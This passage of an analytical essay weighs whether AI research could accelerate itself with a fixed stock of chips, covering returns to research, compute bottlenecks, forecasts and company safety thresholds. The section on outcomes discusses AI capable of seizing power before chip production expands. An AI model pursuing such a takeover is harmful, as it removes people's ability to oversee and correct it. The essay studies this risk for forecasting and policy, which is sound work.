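The simulation can't reveal this problem because it assumes that time horizons track automation. Only under that assumption does it imply that learning the horizon's true growth rate would remove almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion. If AI never learned to do the 10% of research work that depends most on judgement, the capability condition would fail however fast the horizon grew. Research output could still rise about 370-fold if σ were 0.61, enough for a period of very rapid progress, but only tenfold if σ were zero.

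### The compute behind the time horizon

Time horizons grew while developers were also using much more training compute, so Tadepalli counts only the part of the growth that came from software. The 46% share comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them mostly show the effect of training compute. Doubling the compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%.

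Compute alone could not explain the historical trend. To account for the rest, algorithms must have made training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, a continuous rate of 1.27, while training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, a rate of 1.50. Software's share of the combined rate is therefore 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50), or 0.46. The 95% interval for the algorithmic rate is 0.67 to 3.61, and Whitfill and colleagues advise caution because only two model families show the effect of compute.

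The same paper's forecasting model rules out a software-only explosion by assuming that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and not on research labour, whether human or AI. If compute stopped growing, the horizon growth that comes from software would eventually stop too. With compute growing as OpenAI projected in 2025, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. Whitfill and colleagues made the assumption about labour partly for simplicity and call it contestable, so the forecast is not evidence against an explosion. However, adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still slows horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

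Tadepalli's calculation of the share doesn't rely on that assumption, but it applies a share from years when experiment compute was growing fast to a future in which the stock of chips is fixed. The model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, which could keep progress from accelerating even if both ratios are above 1. As a rough indication of the effect, when Tadepalli includes experiment compute, the growth of research effort rises from 0.86 to 1.15 a year, which lowers the efficiency ratio to 0.80 and the capability ratio to about 2.6.

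Two other omissions in the model could make an explosion look less likely than it is. If AI chose research directions better than any human could, this would count only as greater efficiency at that task, even though better choices might improve all the research that followed. The model also assumes that humans still do some tasks at every level of technology, so it can't describe what would happen after AI took over every task.

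## Defined by milestones, thresholds and outcomes

Tadepalli's two ratios depend on growth rates that nobody can observe directly. AI companies and forecasters more often define an explosion by an event, such as AI taking over all of AI research, or progress reaching twice its previous pace. Events are easier to recognise than ratios, and anyone can check later whether a forecast event happened. But most of these events could happen without a software-only intelligence explosion, and some might not happen during one.

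### Full automation of AI research

One such event is "recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic defines as AI building its own successor unaided. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, states that the company has not reached this point and might never reach it. A company where AI did 95% of the research and progress ran at ten times the old pace would still not meet this definition.

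A company could also meet the standard and still see its progress slow afterward if r is below 1. Favaro and Clark expect that once AI builds its successors, the pace will depend entirely on how much compute the AI systems have or how quickly they find more efficient algorithms.

Anthropic also forecast a milestone in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says such systems should at a minimum be able to advance AI without human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would. It counts the forecast as wrong if AI clearly can't do this by the start of July 2027. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, writing in late 2025, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.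 Because AI only has to match the human pace, it could reach this milestone without progress speeding up.

### How much of the research AI already does

Under a definition based on full automation, the obvious evidence is the share of the work that AI does now. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before Claude Code launched in February 2025. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic put the share for September above 90%.

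The amount of code has grown even faster. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing put the increase at more than 45 times for the third quarter. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code whatever their quality. The later figure makes the problem plainer, since Anthropic's engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as productive between spring and summer. Redwood Research had noticed the same problem a year earlier. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them only 20–40% faster at a time when AI probably already wrote most of the company's committed code.

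Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026. It covers 378 categories of task in AI research and development and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is much better evidence of full automation than a count of lines of code. But leading a task under supervision still falls short of doing it without people, and the estimate would be too high if the models overrate their own contribution.

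The work that remains is mostly choosing what to study and deciding which results to trust. Anthropic tested Claude's ability to make such choices on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the human's 51% of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview, about five months later, was 64%. However, Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the human's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

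In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

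### What a high automated share leaves open

Suppose coding takes 30% of a research team's time, and AI starts doing all of it instantly. The team finishes the same research in 70% of the time, so it works about 1.4 times as fast, even though AI writes 100% of the code. The speed-up could be smaller if the experiments take as long as before, or larger if the team uses the faster coding to run better experiments.

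Even an exact measure of the speed-up wouldn't be enough to determine r. Two companies could both have fully automated their research, yet progress would slow at the one with an r of 0.7 and accelerate at the one with an r of 1.4.

A rising share also doesn't show that software was responsible. AI may take over more tasks because researchers found better algorithms, because the company bought more chips and trained a larger model, or because it spent more on inference. Only the first would continue if the stock of chips stopped growing.

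Tadepalli's definition uses the automated share more directly, because it depends on how fast the human part of the work shrinks. If we take Anthropic's estimate at face value, that part fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, a continuous rate of about 0.58 a year. With this rate and the other baseline values unchanged, Tadepalli's formula gives a capability ratio of about 1.7 if all of the change came from software. If only 46% of it did, which is Tadepalli's baseline, the ratio is about 0.8 and the condition fails. This calculation is crude, because Tadepalli's share covers tasks that AI can do, whereas Anthropic estimated how much work Claude led. But it shows that the result depends heavily on how much of the change came from software, which the automated share doesn't measure.

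Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They intend people to use the metrics together, because none of them corresponds perfectly to automation or its effects. Several would help to separate the possibilities above:

| Proposed metric | What it could add | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
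| Trials comparing people with AI | Whether AI can do research tasks as well as people | How much the whole company speeds up |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people have stopped doing | Whether the remaining tasks hold up the rest |
| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people or adding to their work | How much research the AI systems do |
| Division of compute between uses | Whether more chips are going to experiments or to AI researchers | How much progress the extra compute caused |
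| Capital's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from staff to compute | Whether the compute runs AI researchers or experiments |

The division of compute is probably the most useful of these for a software-only explosion, because a company could report it alongside its total stock of chips. Chan and colleagues consider it relatively easy for companies to track, and they suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

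Most of the other metrics concern oversight. They include how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how many of its errors human reviewers miss. These metrics matter because automation could weaken human control of AI research even if progress never accelerated, but they wouldn't help to estimate r.

### Calendar gaps between milestones

Other forecasters define the speed of an explosion by the time between two levels of ability. The best-known example comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its current model, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced in December 2025, uses five milestones:

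| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do all AI research, with research taste that matches the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
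| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as the best exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

"Research taste" means skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Some milestones are much easier to observe than others. A company would know if it no longer needed its programmers, but outsiders would struggle to tell when AI had reached the SIAR milestone, because it measures superiority in standard deviations of an imaginary, unlimited population of researchers.

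The older *AI 2027* model calculated each gap between milestones separately. Its forecasters estimated how long people alone would need to get from one to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed up the research. Suppose people would need eight years, and AI makes research five times as fast at the first milestone and 20 times as fast at the second. The gap would then last between 5 and 19 months, depending on how quickly the speed-up grows between the two.

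The newer model simulates a leading developer's progress and calculates the time between milestones from the simulated dates. Before the Automated Coder arrives, AI mostly speeds up coding, which lets the developer carry out experiments faster. After that, automated coding matters less and less because the developer has limited compute for experiments, and further speed-ups come mainly from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. The original version dated the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons, and the project has since added two alternatives, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

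Research taste alone can sustain an acceleration if it improves faster than good experiments become harder to find. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity", in which, after full automation, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes less time than the last, with no extra compute and no improvement in coding. This is close to the returns-to-research definition with chips held fixed.

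In the December 2025 version, the median simulation failed this test because each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. In the older model, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the last. The ratio between successive doubling times in that model was 2^(1/r − 1), and by the same formula a 20% lengthening corresponds to an r of about 0.8. But doublings got shorter in 38% of the December 2025 simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as fast as in the older model.

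The gap could still be short when taste alone wasn't enough, because the simulated developer keeps getting more chips. Using parameters from Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model omits AI's possible contribution to designing and making chips. These changes are reasonable for forecasting when superintelligence will arrive, but they make the odds less useful as an estimate of a software-only explosion.

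### The forecasts of November 2026

The project has moved its forecasts earlier several times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

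The largest change came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They also compared several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

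| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's figures on levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the growing uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

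The first three methods don't include any further acceleration from automation, so a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 even if AI's contribution to research never produced a self-sustaining acceleration. Its arrival would meet the full-automation definition, but people using r would still need to find out whether the doublings are getting shorter.

The last method gives the earliest date, but it keeps only unusual simulations, in which AI's research taste already tends to be high. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Filtering this way is right if the model is sound and the world resembles one of its rarer outcomes. But the surprise might instead mean that the model handles automation badly, in which case the remaining simulations are a poor guide to the next year. Lifland and colleagues looked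 into why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast date moved later.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects mainly to the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research, but people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually think AI will need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect however good the AI researchers are. Faster progress at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds. I think the objection is right about what the evidence covers, though it doesn't show that the step will be slow.

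Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complains that people who compare "timelines" often mean different events. Some mean the date when an AI system gains a certain ability, and others mean the date when people can no longer change the course of events. Two forecasters could therefore agree about how fast AI will improve and still give dates years apart.

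### Company thresholds

AI companies need events that they can act on, so their safety policies set thresholds for AI's effect on research. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic checks whether progress is running at twice the fastest rate it had previously sustained, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. Other companies have chosen different speeds and different points of comparison:

| Policy | Threshold | Compared with |
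|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress twice as fast, with AI plausibly the cause | The fastest earlier sustained rate |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 ("Critical" level) | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | AI use that makes AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |

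OpenAI's framework also had a lower level, called "High," at which a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would. Google DeepMind's framework had a separate level for AI that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

A company whose rate of progress tripled because of AI would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one. Whether it passed Google DeepMind's would depend on what "substantially" means. The baselines also matter, because if progress had already sped up in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI's help, doubling the fastest earlier rate would be harder than doubling the 2024 rate.

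None of these thresholds requires a fixed stock of chips or progress that keeps accelerating. A company that doubled its pace and then stayed at the new pace for ten years would pass Anthropic's threshold, even though r could be well below 1. Conversely, with an r of 1.2 and no initial jump, a self-sustaining acceleration could begin without crossing any threshold based on speed.

These features of the thresholds are weaknesses in a definition of a software-only explosion, but they make sense in a safety policy. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model, whatever causes it. A company also can't wait several years to learn whether r is above 1.

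### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's case that automated research poses low risks show how hard even a simple threshold is to apply. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence inadequate.

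The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR gave more weight to its own tests of the model and to the lack of public reports that the model had automated a field of research. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument. A threshold based on speed, unlike one based on full automation, covers that case.

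According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

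METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance by itself and is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. But any policy with a numerical threshold will produce borderline cases like this, and the company doing the measuring also has an interest in the result.

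### Outcomes

A government may care more about where AI progress leads than about how it accelerates. Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen therefore ask whether a developer could build AI capable of taking over the world before AI had massively increased chip production, which they define as more than ten times the long-running trend. They count AI as capable of takeover if it would have more than a 25% chance of success when nobody else had powerful AI. The AI could take over for itself or help its developers or a foreign government seize power.

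Chip production matters here because expanding it is slow and hard to hide, so the rest of the world would see how powerful AI had become. Expanding production would also give other people some influence. If a developer needed ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips, ASML and the Dutch government could demand safety measures. A developer that could reach the same level of AI with existing chip production wouldn't need their cooperation.

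Greenblatt and Mallen list several ways this could happen without a software-only explosion. The developer might buy many more of the chips that factories can already make. Greenblatt and Mallen don't count converting factories from phone chips to AI chips as new production, and when they wrote, AI used only around 15% of the chip manufacturer TSMC's most advanced capacity. A single large algorithmic advance, or a one-time speed-up from automation that later fades, might also be enough. But a software-only explosion might be too slow to produce this outcome before chip production took off.

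Greenblatt put the chance that this outcome is feasible at about 75%, assuming that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, and the chance that it happens at about 60%. In a reply to a reader, Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50%, defining it as one that raises effective compute more than 500-fold above the existing trend. If both estimates rest on the same assumptions, at least a third of the 75% comes from the other routes. Evidence that r is below 1 would therefore lower the chance of the outcome, but much of that chance would remain.

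Another reader pointed out a problem with the definition of takeover-capable AI. If no one else had powerful AI, a leading company might have a 25% chance of taking over with today's systems, because it would have years to build better ones without competition. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was awkward and proposed instead that AI count as takeover-capable once plausible action by known human institutions, over a few months, could no longer prevent a takeover. This fits the original concern better, but an observer would have to judge how well governments would respond to something they had never faced.

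In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil, who led the work on estimating r from chess engines, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% covers a similar level of ability with a deadline a year earlier, but it doesn't require an explosion to be the cause. This difference in the question could explain part of the gap between the forecasts, although the 11 years between 2029 and Erdil's median suggest that most of it is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

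## Whether research can speed up while computing power for experiments stays fixed

Much of the disagreement about a software-only intelligence explosion is about experiments. Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and training takes chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips could have millions of AIs doing research, but they would all have to share the same hardware for their experiments. Sceptics argue that each extra researcher would then contribute less, and that progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

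If the sceptics are right, an explosion is impossible under only some definitions. A definition based on full automation could still be met, because AI could take over all of AI research however scarce experiments were. Their view undermines the condition that r be above 1, which assumes that AI labour can raise research effort without limit. If an explosion is defined by how many years of progress happen in one year, whether it is possible depends on how much faster research can get before experiments hold it back.

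### The ceiling on speed

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

research effort = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is compute for experiments and L is research labour, human and AI together. Both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how well one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). This σ is for substitution between labour and experiments, whereas Tadepalli's value of 0.61 was for substitution between different research tasks.

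Suppose ρ is −0.2, and AI labour grows without limit while E stays at 1. The term L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, which leaves (½)^(−5) = 32. Research can therefore become at most 32 times as fast, however many AI researchers the company has. If ρ is −1, the same calculation gives a maximum of 2 times as fast.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
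| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software-only explosion. They took a σ of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing, which puts ρ at about −0.4, and concluded that the explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100.

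These differences greatly affect how many years of progress could fit into one year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to software. A ceiling of 5.7 therefore allows at most 2.8 years of total progress in a year, just short of their three-year mark, even if ideas get no harder to find. A ceiling of 32 allows up to 16 years, so progress could still reach the ten-year mark.

The feedback-loop condition can hold under any of these ceilings until AI labour becomes so plentiful that more of it adds little to research effort.

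### The conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this production function into the research equation. They assume that AI can perfectly replace human researchers and that only software improves. In the notation used for the returns to research effort, where r is λ/β, software then grows explosively under these conditions:

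| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 (labour and compute are substitutes) | r > 1 |
| σ exactly 1 | r × labour's weight > 1 |
| σ below 1 (labour and compute are complements) | β < 0 |

The top row is the familiar condition. In the middle row, adding labour always helps, but less than adding both labour and compute. If the two are weighted equally, r has to be above 2.

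The condition in the bottom row is much harder to meet. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so the growth rate keeps rising only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and ideas have usually become harder to find.

The conditions describe what happens eventually, and they treat a σ of 0.95 the same as a σ of zero, though the two are very different in practice. With equal weights, a σ of 0.95 limits research to 2^19, or more than 500,000, times today's pace, and software would probably reach its own limits long before research got that fast. With a σ of zero, extra labour adds nothing unless experiments increase with it. So finding that σ is below 1 would settle whether a large explosion is possible only if σ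 were well below 1.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to staff. A company that keeps its costs down should respond by using far more compute per employee if the two are good substitutes, but only slightly more if they are poor substitutes, because it then needs both. The estimate of σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

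This analysis has two versions. The first measures research compute and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and an explosion remains possible if r is above 1.

The second version measures how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. It uses this measure because tests on tiny models may reveal little about the newest systems, in which case experiments have to grow along with the models. The estimated σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace frontier-scale experiments at all.

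The results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. In both versions, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. When compute is measured by its own price, they were buying more of it as it became cheaper, as one would expect with substitutes. When it is measured by the price of a frontier-scale experiment, their share of spending on it grew even as it became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace it.

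Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods (standard errors in brackets):

| Data or method | σ, using research compute | σ, using frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
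| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but estimates from the first version vary more than that suggests. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ falls to 0.89, which makes the two inputs complements, and with data from 2020 onwards it is less than one standard error above 1. A σ of 0.89 would still allow research to become about 300 times as fast if the inputs had equal weight. The estimates in the right-hand column stay near or below zero, but they depend on weaker data.

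### The weaknesses of the wage and compute data

The main problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. The estimates depend only on changes, so they would be unaffected if the ratio were off by the same factor throughout, but both could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

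This assumption is especially damaging to the second version because it makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, when the analysis is meant to show how companies traded that number off against labour. The regression also uses training compute to explain research compute, which in these data is always one third of training compute. That helps explain why the regression fits 98% of the variation.

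The compute figures also look too low. One reader calculated that they imply OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute in 2024, when it spent at least $1 billion. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year reverses the ratio of research to training compute, with about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and similar work and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define training and research differently, but in that case nobody outside the companies knows how the balance has changed since 2014.

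The wage data come from company accounts for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary is 40% of total pay. Their staff numbers include people who don't do research, and they had to guess which chips each company was using. The analysis uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

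Still, σ falls from 2.58 to about zero when the estimate accounts for the size of training runs, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure. This counts against the first version, though it doesn't establish that the second is right. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

### When compute does two-thirds of the work

In 2025, Whitfill and Anson Ho assumed that σ is exactly 1, rather than estimating it, and asked how much of research effort comes from compute. For a company that keeps its costs down in competitive markets, that fraction equals compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59%. A broader calculation that includes stock compensation and excludes staff who don't do research gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used a middle value of two-thirds.

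Labour's weight is then one-third, so holding compute fixed divides r, the returns to research effort, by three. The central estimates of r for three fields of AI fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 3 before the division.

They also estimated r from OpenAI's own growth since late 2022, instead of counting papers. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. With compute weighted at two-thirds and staff at one-third, research effort grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r was slightly below 1 even with compute growing. With compute fixed, r drops to about 0.3.

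This argument holds even without a hard ceiling on progress. When σ is 1, unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress, but the growing difficulty of research still outweighs the growth of AI labour. The argument assumes that compute's share stays at two-thirds, which is true only if σ is 1. If σ is above 1, labour's share rises as AI researchers become plentiful, so the penalty from fixed compute shrinks, whereas if σ is below 1, the penalty grows.

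The result also depends on what r includes. Forethought's range of 1 to 4, which allows for post-training and new capabilities, becomes about 0.3 to 1.3 when divided by three. Forethought instead roughly halved the original range to account for fixed chips. Part of the disagreement about whether r exceeds 1 is therefore about whether compute accounts for half or two-thirds of research progress.

### Davidson's replies

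Davidson thinks that economists' estimates of ρ overstate how much compute would limit AI research. Most of the underlying studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would increase labour by many orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production to use whichever input has become abundant. This takes people years, but Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

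One of Davidson's replies is that experiments could get smaller. Researchers often test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one. If experiments a thousandth of the frontier size are informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation so that they could learn from ever smaller experiments.

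Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. If the same improvement also lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, both inputs in the formula double. Research effort then doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion goes back to r > 1. This is probably the most important reply, because it makes σ irrelevant if the computing power needed for each experiment and each AI researcher falls at the same rate.

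However, the reply works only if experiments don't have to grow along with frontier models. If better software also leads the company to train more capable models, and useful experiments must be a fixed fraction of the size of those models, the number of experiments stays the same. The company could stop enlarging its frontier models for a time while its experiments came to need less computing power. Whether it would learn enough from them depends on how well discoveries at one scale apply at another.

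Davidson adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, provided that the number really fell. But research staff grew over the same period, so this evidence doesn't show how far labour could make up for a much larger shortage.

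Researchers could also choose their experiments better, design them more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. How much this helps depends on the researchers' ability. Economists' estimates of ρ describe what happens when a firm adds more workers, but AI researchers could also become faster and smarter. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, better judgement gets much more out of the same chips. But eight guesses are weak evidence, especially about researchers far better than any human.

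Based on these arguments and conversations with AI researchers, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and argues that within this range compute would hardly matter in the early stages of an explosion. The table of ceilings only partly supports this. With ten times today's labour, research is nearly as fast at a ρ of −0.2 as at a ρ of zero, but with 1,000 times it is only about a third as fast.

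Davidson estimates an overall 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that much total progress would take five years. The estimate allows for the possibility that compute is a hard constraint, but it rests mainly on judgements about what very capable researchers could do with limited chips, which is the point in dispute.

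### An objection to the formula itself

Ryan Greenblatt objects that the formula treats labour and compute symmetrically, so if a fixed stock of compute limits what more labour can achieve, a fixed workforce must also limit what more compute can achieve. He imagines an AI company with today's staff but only an abacus for computing. With a low ρ, the formula implies that modern chips, however powerful, would make the company's progress only a few times faster, which is absurd.

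The history of AI is also hard to reconcile with the view that compute and labour are poor substitutes. Greenblatt estimates that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by only three or four. On that view, labour should have become the bottleneck, and companies should be spending a falling share of their budgets on compute. For example, if compute and labour had equal weight in 2012 and ρ were −0.2, compute would now account for only about 11% of research spending. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI put the share at 59% to 75%.

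Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple formula, but thought it weaker if E stands for near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The number of those experiments has changed little, because models have grown along with the supply of chips. Under this reading, companies have to spend ever more on compute to keep the number constant, which fits their actual spending.

Greenblatt has another thought experiment that applies to both versions. Suppose a rival company has the same chips as OpenAI, but its staff think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Greenblatt expects it to make progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, researchers who are ten times faster than OpenAI's and uniformly excellent should also bring a large gain, because it would be a strange coincidence if extra ability stopped being useful at exactly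 the level of today's staff.

Davidson replied that it may be such a coincidence, and cited today's demand for chips as evidence. Researchers at AI companies ask for more compute, which suggests that experiments already limit their progress. Researchers in the slower company wouldn't ask for more, because they wouldn't have time to use the chips they had. But Davidson finds this hard to fully believe, since even slow researchers could use spare compute to search automatically through many designs.

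These objections weaken the formula more than they weaken the idea of a bottleneck. Greenblatt thinks it somewhat plausible that more compute always speeds up research, while the gain from more labour has a limit. Such a model wouldn't imply anything absurd about the abacus, and under it labour alone still couldn't sustain an acceleration.

### Why some still expect compute to bind

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written in response to the *AI 2027* forecast, argues for a bottleneck without using a formula. It observes that AI progress has closely followed the growth of compute. On this view, more compute has kept progress going even as each new task took more resources to solve, and there is little reason to expect a self-sustaining loop once compute stops growing. The correlation is real, but it can't show how fast software would improve if compute stayed fixed.

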